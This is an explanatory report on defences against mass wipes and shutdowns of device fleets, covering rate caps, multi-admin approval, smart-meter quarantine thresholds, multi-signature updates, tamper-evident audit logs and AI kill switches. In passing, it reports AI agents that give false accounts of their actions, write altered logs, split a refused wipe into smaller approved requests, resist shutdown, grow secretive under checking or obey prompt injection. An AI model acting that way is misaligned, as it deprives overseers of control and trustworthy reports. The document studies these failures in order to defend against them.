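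Microsoft offers a control for each recommendation. Intune's roles define which actions an administrator can take, and on which users and devices. Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service, can require stronger proof of identity or block a suspicious attempt to use powerful functions. A feature called Multi Admin Approval holds a request until a second administrator accepts it. According to *Admin tasks in Microsoft Intune* (LiMiller, 2026), this feature already covered device wipes five weeks before the attack. Organisations could therefore have used it, but each had to set it up for itself.

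None of CISA's three recommendations limits how fast an approved command can spread. They would not stop an intruder who gets past the sign-in and the approval from wiping, within minutes, every device the account can reach.

### Fewer permissions, for less time

An AI agent that reports which laptops have outdated software needs to read the laptops' records, but it doesn't need permission to wipe the laptops. Without that permission, the agent can't use its account to wipe a laptop, even if it makes a mistake or follows a hidden instruction in something it reads. Limiting permissions to what each account needs fails when an organisation adds a permission for a one-off job and forgets to remove it. It also can't protect against the few accounts that must be able to wipe devices, or any account that can change its own role.

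Limiting which devices an account can send commands to reduces the damage it can do. If a company divides 80,000 devices equally among 20 regional administrators, each can wipe only 4,000. The limit fails if administrators can move devices into their own region, or if someone at head office has an account that covers all 20 regions for convenience.

Phishing-resistant sign-in usually relies on a physical security key or a passkey stored on a phone or computer. Either one works only on the genuine website, so a fake sign-in page can't collect anything an attacker could reuse. This stops one of the most common ways of stealing an account. It doesn't protect against an intruder who takes over a computer where the administrator is already signed in, or against an AI agent that signs in properly and then misunderstands its task.

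Temporary privileges give an account its dangerous permissions only when somebody needs them. An administrator who wipes devices for two hours a week would hold that permission about 1% of the time. An intruder who steals the account will probably find the permission switched off, but may be able to switch it on the same way the administrator does, so activation should require a fresh sign-in and, for the most powerful roles, a second person's approval.

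The same approach suits AI agents well, because an organisation can grant permission for one job on one list of devices and let it lapse when the job is done. The limit is much looser for the Change Review Agent, which advises Intune administrators on scripts awaiting approval. Microsoft says the agent's authentication expires if it doesn't run for 90 consecutive days. This cuts off forgotten agents but doesn't restrict one in regular use.

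### Are the two approvers really two people?

With Multi Admin Approval switched on, an intruder with one stolen account can ask for a mass wipe but can't carry it out.

CISA recommends requiring "a second administrative account's approval", but one person can control two accounts. The Stryker attackers created a new administrator account during the attack. If an intruder can make such an account an approver, the second approval gives no protection. CISA partly addresses this by listing role changes among the actions that should need approval. A stronger rule would require an existing approver to accept each new one and then impose a wait of at least a day, during which all approvers are notified.

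Approvers may also accept requests by habit. Intune puts approval requests in the same queue as security fixes and users' requests to run programs with extra rights. LiMiller presents this as a way to respond faster, but somebody who has accepted 40 harmless requests in a morning may not read the next one carefully. Organisations can reduce this risk by requiring approval for only a few dangerous commands and prominently showing the number of affected devices. If approvers had to type that number, they would be less likely to mistake a request to wipe 78,000 laptops for a request to wipe one.

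AI review creates a less obvious problem. The chance that a harmful request gets through is:

chance that the requester makes it × chance that the reviewer misses it

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI agent wrongly asks to wipe devices in 1% of confusing cases. A human reviewer who misses a tenth of these mistakes would reduce the rate to 0.1%. If the reviewer is instead a second copy of the same model, and the wording that misled the first copy also misleads the second nine times out of ten, the rate would be 0.9%, hardly better than having no reviewer. The rate would be 0.01% if the two copies, each wrong in 1% of cases, made their mistakes independently.

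A model from a different developer would probably make fewer of the same mistakes, although an instruction hidden in a script could still mislead both models. A short conventional program that rejects any wipe of more than 20 devices is a more independent check, because the wording of a request can't change its result.

An administrator who usually agrees with the Change Review Agent's recommendations may gradually stop reading the scripts, leaving the AI as the only real reviewer. This would be hard to detect afterwards, because Microsoft's logs for the agent leave out the details of its recommendations. Asking administrators to record their own judgement before they see the agent's would help, though it would take up some of the time the agent saves.

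### How much would a rate cap have saved?

The attackers who hit Stryker reportedly wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours, or about 444 a minute. If someone had stopped the commands after 30 minutes, the company would have lost about 13,300 devices. A cap of 500 wipes an hour would have reduced that loss to about 250.

The number of devices lost is the cap multiplied by the time it takes to halt the commands, up to the size of the fleet:

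| Time until somebody halts the commands | Devices lost at 444 a minute | Devices lost at 500 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4,400 | 83 |
| 30 minutes | 13,300 | 250 |
| 3 hours | 80,000 | 1,500 |
| 60 hours, roughly a weekend | 80,000 | 30,000 |

The last row shows that a cap only delays a fleet-wide shutdown. The cap also needs an alarm that reaches someone who can stop the commands, including at night and on Sundays.

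The figure of 250 assumes that the system spaces commands evenly, at about eight a minute. If it allowed 500 in each clock hour, an intruder could send 500 just before ten o'clock and another 500 just after. Counting commands over the previous 60 minutes would prevent this, and an additional limit per minute would prevent the first 500 from going out all at once. Intune limits bulk actions to 100 devices at a time, but this doesn't cap the rate, because an administrator can send one batch after another.

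A company that replaces each of its 80,000 devices every four years retires 20,000 a year, or about 80 each working day. Even a cap of 200 wipes a day would leave plenty of room for normal work. A school that erases all its devices each summer would need an exception, but it knows the date months in advance.

The account that sends commands must not be able to change the cap. Otherwise an intruder with an administrator's account can raise it and send the wipe commands a minute later. The software vendor could enforce the cap on its own servers, or the organisation could pass commands through a separate gateway with different administrators. Raising the cap should then require approval from other people and some delay.

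The cap on disabling devices also has to cover all accounts together, or an intruder could get around it by creating more accounts. Locks, stops and erasures should all count towards one total. The cap should count the devices affected rather than the commands sent, because a single script or settings change can reach thousands of devices.

### How do Britain's smart meters hold back unusual commands?

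Britain's smart meter network already works partly in this way. The meters contain a switch that controls a home's electricity supply (NCSC, *CPA Security Characteristic Electricity Smart Metering Equipment*, 2021), so a flood of false commands could leave many homes without power. In most cases, suppliers must send their commands through a central network run by the Data Communications Company (DCC), under an industry rulebook called the Smart Energy Code.

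The Code gives special treatment to critical commands, a category that includes cutting off a home's supply. For newer meters, the process in Smart Energy Code Company's *Service Request Processing Document* works as follows:

1. The supplier sends a signed request. The DCC checks the signature and confirms that the supplier has the right to send that kind of request.
2. The DCC translates the request into a command the meter can read and returns it to the supplier.
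3. The supplier checks that the command matches its original request, signs it and sends it back.
4. The DCC counts how many commands of that type it has already processed in a set period, adds one, and compares the total with a limit.
5. If the total is within the limit, the DCC adds its own authentication code and sends the command to the meter. If not, it holds the command in quarantine and notifies the supplier.

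The finished command therefore carries both the supplier's signature and the DCC's code. The DCC adds its code only after the count, so a command over the limit is neither completed nor sent.

Suppose a supplier normally cuts off 200 homes a day and has a daily limit of 300. If an intruder in its systems sends 50,000 commands overnight, 300 homes lose power and the DCC holds the other 49,700 commands. The network carries more than 40 million messages a day, according to DCC's *Securing energy in a digital world*. Counting messages is practical at that scale, although reading every one wouldn't be.

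Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures* require a supplier to submit any change to its limits in a signed file, which the DCC has up to 72 hours to process, or 24 if the supplier can justify the urgency. Each file has a higher sequence number than the last, so an intruder can't resubmit an old file with looser limits. If the proposed limits don't fit the DCC's guidance, the DCC phones a senior officer at the supplier to confirm them, using contact details it already holds, so an intruder who controls the supplier's computers would still have to deceive that officer.

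If a supplier hasn't set a limit for a type of critical command, the limit defaults to zero, so the DCC quarantines every command of that type instead of letting them all through.

The main weakness is that each supplier chooses its own limits and can release its own quarantined commands by sending another signed file that marks each one "Release" or "Delete". An intruder with both the supplier's account and the key for signing these files could release the quarantined commands, although the DCC may take up to 24 hours to act on the file, which gives the supplier some time to notice. If the supplier does nothing, the commands stay available for 120 hours, then the DCC archives them and deletes them 30 days later.

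Other rules partly make up for this. The DCC also limits the total number of commands from all users combined, and the values inside certain messages, according to Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection*. If commands exceed one of these limits, the DCC investigates and can require the supplier to delete them. Suppliers must also pass an independent security assessment before using the network and another every year, according to Smart Energy Code Company's *Your Security and Privacy Obligations*.

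This is a better model for other fleets than anything in CISA's advice, since a separate organisation enforces the limit. It is harder to judge how well it would work in practice, because the Code doesn't list the limits suppliers have chosen. A supplier with a daily limit of 20,000 disconnections would get little protection.

### Updates that need several signatures

A malicious update can disable devices as thoroughly as a wipe command, and a rate cap on wipe commands won't stop it. Manufacturers sign their updates, but if one key is enough, anyone who steals it can sign an update that every device will accept. The Update Framework, a published design for securing software updates, divides signing among several roles, each with its own keys, and requires more than one signature for the important roles.

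Suppose a manufacturer uses five keys to approve software and requires signatures from any three. An update then goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer installs a root file on each device before selling it. The file lists the trusted keys, what each may sign, and how many signatures each role needs.
2. Three keyholders separately sign a list of approved updates. The list gives the size of each update and its hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anybody alters them.
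3. An automated server regularly signs a notice of which list is the latest. Its key is easier to steal because it is always online, but it can't approve new software.
4. The device checks that the notice is current, counts the valid signatures on the list, downloads the update and calculates its hash. It installs the update only if everything matches.
5. If somebody steals a key, the holders of the root keys sign a new root file that leaves it out.

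A failed check ends the process. In an early version of the design, hosted by the software project Nmap, a device trusts an update only if it finds three valid signatures, and it needs no other reason to trust it.

If an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least three out of five is about 1 in 100,000. If all five keys are on one badly protected computer, the chance rises to around 1%. Requiring three signatures rather than all five also lets the manufacturer keep issuing updates if two keyholders lose their keys.

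The root keys matter most because they control who can sign what. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* explains that a quorum of these keys assigns groups of signers to their roles. Signed files also expire unless somebody renews them, so an attacker can't hide a security fix indefinitely by showing devices an old list.

The customer can hold one of the keys used to sign updates. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a guide from the software company Foundries.io, describes an offline signing key that belongs to the fleet's administrator, and a separate signature requirement for devices in production. If those devices require the customer's signature, the supplier can't update the fleet alone. A similar arrangement could give a bus operator like Ruter a veto over the manufacturer's updates. Uptane, a standard for vehicle updates, already uses the same kind of signing roles, but the manufacturer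 would still have to choose to give its customers a key.

Requiring several signatures protects against a stolen key, but not against a mistake all the signers share. Three CrowdStrike engineers could have signed the faulty update of July 2024 in good faith. The extra signatures also add little protection if the keys are held by three AI agents running on the same model, or by three people who sign whatever arrives from the build server.

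### Staged release and separate management systems

A staged release sends an update to a small group of devices first and continues only if they still work. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. If the company had first sent it to 1% of them and waited for the results, the update might have crashed only about 85,000.

The wait between stages has to be longer than a fault takes to appear. A computer that can't start can't report an error, so the system should treat a missing report as a failure and halt the release automatically. Even then, an update that causes trouble only on a later date will pass through every stage. The first group must also resemble the rest of the fleet, because a trial on the IT department's new laptops is poor evidence of how an update will affect ten-year-old machines in a hospital.

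Organisations can stage commands as well as updates. If an AI agent tries to wipe 2,000 laptops, the management system can allow 20 wipes and hold the rest until the next day. Complaints from the 20 users would probably reveal a mistake before it affected the other 1,980.

Running separate management systems for different parts of a fleet goes further than limiting an account to one region, because each system has its own administrators, credentials and software. Like having administrators who make mistakes independently, this doesn't necessarily reduce the average number of devices lost, but it makes losing the whole fleet at once extremely unlikely. This is especially valuable for connected cars, because spreading them over 20 networks could keep a breach of any one network from cutting parts of a city off from each other.

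Separate systems cost more to run, and a small company may neglect some of them. If neglect doubled each system's chance of a breach, the average loss would double too. The systems are also no longer separate if one sign-in service controls access to all of them.

### What if the whole fleet needs a repair tonight?

With a limit of 500 devices an hour, a repair for a security flaw would take 160 hours, or nearly a week, to reach 80,000 devices. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the limit could leave much of the fleet exposed.

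How fast a company should send out a repair depends on whether the flaw or the repair is more dangerous. Suppose a rushed repair has a 1% chance of disabling every device that receives it. Sending it to all 80,000 devices at once would disable 800 on average. The company could instead try it on 800 devices first and then send it to the rest over a day, so that the average device waits about 12 hours. If the trial would reveal any fault, a bad repair would disable eight devices on average. If attackers disable 0.5% of the unrepaired devices each day, they would disable about 200 more during the wait. The slower approach would therefore lose about 208 devices on average, compared with 800.

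If attackers were disabling 5% a day, the slower release would lose about 2,000 devices to them, and the company should move faster. The two approaches do equally well at about 2% a day. These figures are invented, and a company under attack would know them only roughly, but many urgent fixes can probably wait for at least a short trial.

Britain's smart meter network has faced the same conflict. In a security exercise, the committee responsible for the Code's security found that suppliers recovering from an attack might need to send far more commands than their limits allowed. The DCC had no authority to raise those limits. Smart Energy Code Company's *MP265 Modification Report* (2024) describes a proposal to let the DCC raise them, with the committee's approval, until the backlog cleared. The design, build and first tests would cost an estimated £200,000 to £300,000, and the industry planned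 to vote on the proposal in August 2025.

An emergency power like this can also become a way around the limit. As of December 2024, the number of committee members needed for a decision had not been settled, and the draft in Smart Energy Code Company's *MP265 legal text* describes the changes as temporary but sets no maximum length. These gaps matter because an intruder could fake an emergency or cause a real one. An exception is safer if it needs more approvers than usual, applies to one named repair and ends automatically after a few hours. Organisations should choose the approvers in advance and practise reaching them at night.

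An emergency sometimes requires a mass shutdown. If a robotaxi company discovers that its cars may fail to detect pedestrians, a cap of 500 shutdowns an hour would leave many dangerous cars on the road. The company could set a strict cap on commands that stop a car where it is, and a much looser one on commands that tell it to leave traffic, park and accept no more passengers. An intruder could misuse the second command to end the service for the day, but the cars would not block the roads.

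Halting a command should be easier than sending it. One person on the night shift should be able to pause every pending wipe or update without anyone's approval, but restarting them should require two people. An unnecessary pause usually delays the commands by a few hours. That delay can do more harm when a pending update is an urgent security fix, so the second person needs to be quick to reach.

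## What can audit logs do when the damage takes minutes?

An audit log records who or what issued each command, when, and with what result, but it can't stop a command by itself. If attackers wipe 80,000 devices in three hours overnight, an administrator who reads the log the next morning can find out what happened but can't save the devices already wiped. A log can limit a shutdown in progress only if a program reads the entries as they arrive and can halt the remaining commands. The entries also have to contain the right information, and nobody behind the shutdown should be able to rewrite them.

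### What should an entry contain?

Suppose an AI agent that looks after a company's inventory wipes 2,000 laptops. An entry like this invented one would answer most of an investigator's questions:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 2:05 a.m. |
| Who or what asked | Inventory agent, copy 3, working for an administrator named Kim |
| Account | The agent's own account |
| Instruction | Kim's message: "Clear out the laptops we no longer use" |
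| Command and devices | Wipe 2,000 laptops, with a list of serial numbers |
| Approver | Osei, who accepted this exact list at 2:04 a.m. |
| Result | 1,940 erased, 60 offline and still waiting |

The instruction an AI agent acted on is easy to leave out of a log. An administrator can explain the next day what they were trying to do, but an agent's account of its own actions may be wrong, as Jason Lemkin found when Replit's agent told him he couldn't restore his database. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the instruction as a field worth logging because it connects an action to a purpose that a person approved. If the log showed that the instruction to wipe the laptops came from a help-desk ticket instead of from Kim, the investigator would suspect prompt injection.

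The list of devices matters just as much. A draft from the IETF, the body that develops technical standards for the internet, sets out the minimum an AI agent's log should contain, including the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the action it requested and whether the system authorised it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that this minimum leaves out details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log that met the minimum might show that an agent had requested a wipe without showing how many laptops the request covered.

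The log should also record refused requests. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' logs rarely show retries and approvals as separate steps. Suppose Osei refuses to let the agent wipe 2,000 laptops. The agent then asks to wipe 100 at a time until he has approved 20 requests. A log of completed commands would show 20 ordinary approvals and omit his original refusal.

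Official guidance recommends even more detailed logs. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on AI agents. According to the news site TechInformed, it tells organisations to monitor everything an agent does, including its tool use and internal reasoning, and to require a person's approval before any logs are deleted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends recording the plans an agent considered and rejected. This advice isn't binding, although some laws separately require logs.

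### How can an investigator tell that somebody has changed the log?

One common method links the entries with digests. A digest is a hash of an entry's contents, like those that protect signed updates, and each entry also carries the digest of the one before. Real digests are much longer than the invented ones here:

| Entry | Contents | Digest of previous entry | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:00, Kim's account signs in | None | 4c1 |
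| 2 | 2:05, Kim's account wipes 2,000 laptops | 4c1 | 9e7 |
| 3 | 2:30, Kim's account signs out | 9e7 | b20 |

If an intruder changes 2,000 to 2 in the second entry, its digest changes too, say to 61d. The third entry still carries the original digest, 9e7, so anyone who recalculates the digests will find the mismatch. Deleting the second entry would also create a mismatch, because the third entry, which carries 9e7, would then follow the first, whose digest is 4c1.

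But an intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate the digests. They can put 61d in the third entry and give that entry a new digest, say d58, so that all three entries match. They can also delete the third entry without leaving a mismatch, because no later entry refers to it.

To catch this, the organisation needs a copy that the intruder can't reach. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents from a separate machine, lets operators save the latest digest in outside storage where entries can be added but not changed. If the saved digest is b20 and the log now ends in d58, somebody has rewritten the log.

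A saved digest reveals that a log entry was changed but can't restore the original, so a copy of the full log is better. The copy should have different administrators from the management system, or one stolen account could erase both the log and its copy. The attack on Stryker disabled virtual servers as well as laptops, and a log stored only on one of those servers might have been lost. The organisation itself may also want to hide something. Another draft submitted to the IETF warns that operators can alter their own logs, and proposes that an independent party keep the evidence.

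### An unaltered log can still be wrong

Digests show whether an entry has changed since the software wrote it, but not whether it was originally true. In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues made an AI coding tool write false records of its own work. In 14 runs the tool left out the AI model's reply, in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, and the digests matched in all 28 runs.

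Unmodified software can also leave gaps in its logs. A second tool, run exactly as released, left requests from the model out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, with no indication that anything was missing.

In tests by Dai and colleagues, comparing each log record with a second one kept by separate software detected alterations far better than having an AI model read the log carefully. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The best of the three models tested flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. The researchers set the comparison rules before they made the records, which makes the result more convincing, although all the runs were small programming tasks.

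None of the 16 agent frameworks examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. An agent's log is easier to check in a device fleet, because devices normally report the result of each command to the management system. If the agent's log lists 20 wipes and 2,000 laptops have reported a wipe or stopped checking in, something is wrong with the agent's log. The joint guidance from May 2026 likewise recommends using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports.

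### Was it Kim or the agent?

Suppose the log shows that Kim's account ordered a mass wipe. Kim may have ordered it, an intruder may have stolen the account, or an AI agent may have been using it.

The third possibility is realistic. According to Microsoft's documentation from early 2026, Intune's Change Review Agent runs under the identity of the administrator account used to set it up. The same arrangement would be a serious problem with a more powerful agent.

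With only the account name, the investigator can tell when the command went out and which devices received it, but not which of the three suspects sent it. The computer's network address might help, unless the intruder was working from Kim's own computer. Zhao gives an invented example with the same problem, in which an agent shares an email account with people. The mail server shows four emails sent from the account, but the agent's log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have sent it. Zhao concludes that the evidence can't show which of these happened.

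Other records could narrow it down, but those for the Change Review Agent have gaps. According to Microsoft, the logs don't show when a run finishes, so an investigator might learn that somebody started the agent at 2:00 but not whether it was still running at 2:05. Only the user who set up the agent can see its session details, and that user may be the main suspect. Removing the agent also deletes its suggestions and activity history.

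### Should each agent have its own identity?

Microsoft has begun to give agents identities separate from those of administrators. Microsoft's *Vulnerability Remediation Agent* describes this change for another Intune agent, which was under way by May 2026. Copies of that agent that still use a person's identity stop working 90 days after the change is released, and an administrator can't switch an agent back to a person's identity. Microsoft may since have made the same change to the Change Review Agent.

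If Kim and the agent have separate identities, Microsoft's logs can show whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent carried out an action. An organisation can also give the agent fewer permissions than Kim has, and disable it without locking her out. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends this separation in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

Even when an agent has its own identity, a log entry under that identity doesn't prove that the agent issued the command. Several agents can share one blueprint, the template from which Microsoft's system creates them. According to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), the blueprint holds the sign-in credentials, so someone who steals them may be able to act as any of those agents. The log would then attribute the thief's commands to an agent.

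An audit log can also leave it unclear whether a person or an agent really made a decision. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2025) describes an agent that helps review who has access to what. The agent makes recommendations under its own identity, but the log records the final decision under the human reviewer's identity. That record is accurate if the reviewer thought about the decision, but it looks the same if they accepted the recommendation without reading it.

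The log should therefore identify both the agent and the person it was working for. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, proposes exploring ways to link actions to both. It sets no requirements and asks the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions.

When several agents work together, separate names aren't enough to show which one caused the harm, because the agent that issues a harmful command may have received bad information from another. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) tested how well an investigation could identify the agent responsible for an incident, using a score that falls with both missed culprits and false accusations. Investigations scored 29.7% with ordinary records and 95.5% with records that linked each message to the agent that used it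 and to what happened next.

Giving each agent its own identity seems well worth the trouble. It adds accounts for the organisation to protect, but without it an investigator cannot tell which agent ordered a mass wipe.

### Deterring misuse and reconstructing events

A log can discourage people who fear being caught. An employee who knows that every wipe is recorded under their name will probably hesitate to misuse the command. Attackers in another country have much less to fear, and an AI agent has no job to lose. Agents that expect to be checked may even become more secretive, as seems to have happened in the Hugging Face attack.

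After a shutdown, administrators can use the log to guide repairs as well as to assign blame. In the invented entry, 60 laptops were offline and had not yet received the wipe command, so an administrator could still save them by cancelling it. Technicians can use the serial numbers to find and collect the other 1,940, which can shorten the recovery.

A log is only useful to people who can read it. Baidu's logs probably show whether an engineer's command stopped its taxis in Wuhan, but the public can't see those logs.

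### How quickly must an automatic halt work?

Suppose a company's management system halts all wipes once it has counted 50 within ten minutes. At the Stryker attackers' reported average of about 444 a minute, the count would reach 50 in about seven seconds. As with a rate cap, the further loss depends on how long the commands continue after that:

| What triggers the halt | Delay after the 50th wipe | Devices lost |
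|---|---|---|
| A count before each command leaves | None | 50 |
| A program that reads entries as they arrive | 10 seconds | About 120 |
| A program that receives entries every 15 minutes | Up to 15 minutes | Up to about 6,700 |
| A person who responds to an alert | 1 hour | About 26,700 |

The most useful improvement may therefore be to deliver log entries sooner, rather than to analyse them better. Microsoft, for example, monitors agents for six kinds of suspicious behaviour, including spikes in sign-ins, but it calls these checks "offline", meaning they run after the activity. An administrator can then disable the agent. This might stop an agent that misbehaves for days, but a mass wipe could be over by then.

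An intruder who knew the limit could send 49 wipes every ten minutes and still disable about 7,000 devices a day. A second limit on the daily total would catch this. As with a rate cap, the intruder's account must not be able to change or disable the halt.

Checking each command before it runs doesn't have to slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe tests of Aegis, a program that examines an agent's actions and can allow them, block them or hold them for a person to review. It typically added 8.3 thousandths of a second, and it stopped all 48 attacks in the test. However, a program that misses about 6% of similar attacks could still stop all 48, and real attackers could adapt. The tests also didn't involve fleets of devices.

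### What do false alarms cost?

Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless actions, or 1.2%. At that rate, staff running a fleet whose agents issue 1,000 commands a day would get about 12 false alarms daily. If each alarm halted all commands for 15 minutes, the fleet would be without remote management for three hours a day. Staff would probably start dismissing the alarms unread or turn the system off.

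Counting wipes should produce far fewer false alarms, because a company with 80,000 devices might retire only about 80 on a normal working day. But an administrator who retired 100 old laptops in one batch would set off an alarm with a limit of 50. Raising the limit to 150 would avoid this, but a real attack could then wipe another 100 devices before the alarm went off. Either limit would be reasonable for office laptops, but even 50 would be far too many for home ventilators, so patients would have to rely on the devices' own safety checks.

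How much harm a false alarm does also depends on which commands it delays. An administrator can wait until morning to retire an old laptop but needs to lock a stolen one containing patients' records immediately. A halt that blocks only bulk wipes would still let the administrator lock the stolen laptop. It would also give an intruder less reason to set off alarms on purpose, since a false alarm wouldn't block urgent security repairs.

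## Can the AI be switched off in time, and what stops with it?

An automatic halt on bulk wipes doesn't stop the AI agent that ordered them. The agent could still lock devices, change their settings or pass the job to another agent, so somebody also has to stop the agent. An AI kill switch is a way to stop either one agent or a whole AI model. A well-prepared organisation can probably stop its own agent within minutes, but devices the agent has already disabled stay disabled, and any service that relied on the agent stops too.

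### What does it take to stop an agent?

An agent consists of an AI model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. As Homeland Security Newswire points out, telling an agent to stop is worth little if it can keep using its tools. AI models have already resisted attempts to switch them off, Semafor reported in July 2026, so a reliable stop has to work without the model's cooperation. It takes five actions:

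| Action | What can happen if nobody does it |
|---|---|
| End the agent's process | The agent goes on to its next step |
| Cancel its credentials | Another copy carries on with the same account |
| Prevent a restart | The computer automatically relaunches the agent |
| Cut its network access | A copy that everyone overlooked still reaches the management system |
| Withdraw queued commands | The management system delivers them after the agent has gone |

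Cancelling an AI agent's credentials can take time to cut off its access. Many sign-in services give a program a temporary pass that works until it expires, often about an hour later, even if an administrator disables the account before then. The organisation therefore has to revoke the passes as well, or make them expire very quickly. IT Brew reports that Jim Sherlock of ProCircular recommends credentials with a time limit, which would eventually cut off an agent even if nobody noticed a problem. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises organisations to list all their agents and divide them into small groups whose access they can revoke separately.

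### Stopping the agent doesn't restore the devices

Suppose an agent wrongly orders a wipe of 6,000 laptops, and the management system sends out 400 commands a minute. In this invented timeline, the administrator on call responds quickly:

| Time | What happens | Laptops erased so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 a.m. | The agent orders the wipe | 0 |
| 2:05 | An alarm wakes the administrator | 2,000 |
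| 2:10 | She ends the agent's process | 4,000 |
| 2:12 | She cancels its credentials and blocks a restart | 4,800 |
| 2:13 | She withdraws the remaining commands | 5,200 |
| 9:00 | Technicians start repairs | 5,200 |

The agent did nothing after 2:10, but the management system erased another 1,200 laptops because it already had the commands. If the administrator had paused all outgoing commands at 2:10 and dealt with the agent afterwards, she would have saved those laptops. When an agent can send commands to a fleet of devices, administrators should usually pause the commands before dealing with the agent.

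She saved 800 laptops, but technicians could need days to restore the other 5,200. She should suspend the agent rather than delete it, to preserve its records for investigators.

### What do products sold as AI kill switches do?

CrowdStrike, which released the faulty update of 2024, launched AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express. It is part of Falcon Guardian, which monitors the AI agents inside an organisation. CrowdStrike says an authorised administrator can use it to stop an agent, keep it from relaunching on a chosen computer or group of computers, and bar it from the organisation's network. The product records each action in an audit trail.

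Reports differ on where CrowdStrike's product could stop an agent at launch. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* relays the company's claim that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* says the product would first work at a gateway, a checkpoint for agents' requests, and only "soon" on the computer itself. If so, an agent whose requests bypassed the gateway might have escaped the early version. None of this coverage cites an independent test.

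Even if the product works as CrowdStrike claims, it seems to cover only three of the five actions. TechRadar's description doesn't mention cancelling credentials or withdrawing commands from a management system, so a customer would probably have to do both separately.

CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said companies building agents "never had the off button, and now they do". That is an exaggeration, since TechRadar lists several rival products. Straiker, for example, says its customers can suspend an agent or revoke its access to particular tools and data. Trust3 AI's product can stop an agent automatically when the agent's security score falls below a set level. Kurtz also has a reason to promote the switch, since he called safe agents a "massive market opportunity" for his company.

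CrowdStrike's switch uses the Falcon sensor, which received the faulty update in 2024. The sensor runs on many computers, which makes it useful for stopping agents, but an administrator who selected the wrong group could also stop many harmless agents.

Ariel Parnes, chief operating officer of the cybersecurity company Mitiga, told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". A company might run 40 agents, six of which can wipe devices. If it took ten minutes to work out which of the six was responsible, about 4,400 devices would be wiped in that time at the pace of the Stryker attack. Suspending all six immediately would interrupt five harmless agents, perhaps for an hour, which is usually a much smaller loss.

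Parnes is right that a switch is of little use without detection, but an administrator can pause all wipes at the management system before anyone knows which agent sent them. That makes identifying the agent less urgent, though the company still has to do it before it can safely let the agents resume.

### How would a stand-down drill work?

Homeland Security Newswire proposes that organisations give agents access to their systems only after the agents have passed a stand-down drill. In the drill, the organisation orders the agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and stopped acting. The agents have to be working as a team during the drill, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

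A company could run the drill on 50 spare laptops with a harmless command, such as one that displays a message. It would set ten agents to work on the job together, order them to stop halfway through, and check the following:

1. Does the management system reject every agent's credentials?
2. Do any laptops display the message after the order to stop?
3. Does any agent restart within the next hour?
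4. Has an agent outside the group taken over the work?

The company should also time the delay between the order and the last message. If it is four minutes, an AI sending 400 commands a minute could disable another 1,600 devices during the same delay in a real incident.

An agent that recognises the drill might behave better than it would in an emergency. This matters much less for the first check, because the management system either accepts the credentials or rejects them, whatever the agent is trying to do. The result also applies only to the arrangement the company tested, so the company needs to repeat the drill if somebody later gives an agent a new account or tool.

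### When stopping the AI is itself a mass shutdown

If an AI system dispatches a city's robotaxis, switching it off could leave every car without instructions. Passengers would be no better off than if the AI had deliberately stopped the cars. If a lender relies on an agent to unlock phones after borrowers pay, stopping the agent could leave people locked out of phones they have paid for.

The effect is much wider when a developer withdraws an entire model, because every customer loses it at once, including those whose agents were working properly. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, going offline. According to Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, the government had concluded that the models' guardrails were not strong enough to prevent catastrophic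 cybersecurity incidents.

Lieu called it "a shutdown felt around the world", but he was promoting a bill on AI shutdowns, and the phrase doesn't specify which services stopped or for how long. His office's press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), also uses the suspension to argue for the bill but doesn't name any service it interrupted. The case is good evidence that a government can take a widely used model offline at short notice, but poor evidence of how much harm that does.

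An organisation can reduce its dependence by arranging for a second model, a conventional program or its staff to take over. It can also stop only part of what the AI does. The bill that Lieu was promoting, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), lists several such measures, which could work like this in a fleet:

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the AI down | An agent can send only five wipes an hour | Some harmful commands still get through |
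| Remove one capability | An agent can check laptops but not wipe them | Somebody has to know which capability is dangerous |
| Return to an earlier version | A taxi dispatcher runs on last year's model | The earlier model may have the same flaw |
| Switch to a backup system | Staff dispatch the taxis | The backup may handle fewer cars |

Switching off an AI system can leave far too few people to do its work. Suppose an AI system dispatches 1,000 robotaxis, and ten human dispatchers are on duty who can each look after 20. If the AI is switched off, they can keep 200 cars in service. The other 800 should finish their journeys, park and take no more passengers, but they can do this only if their manufacturer has built them to operate without a dispatcher.

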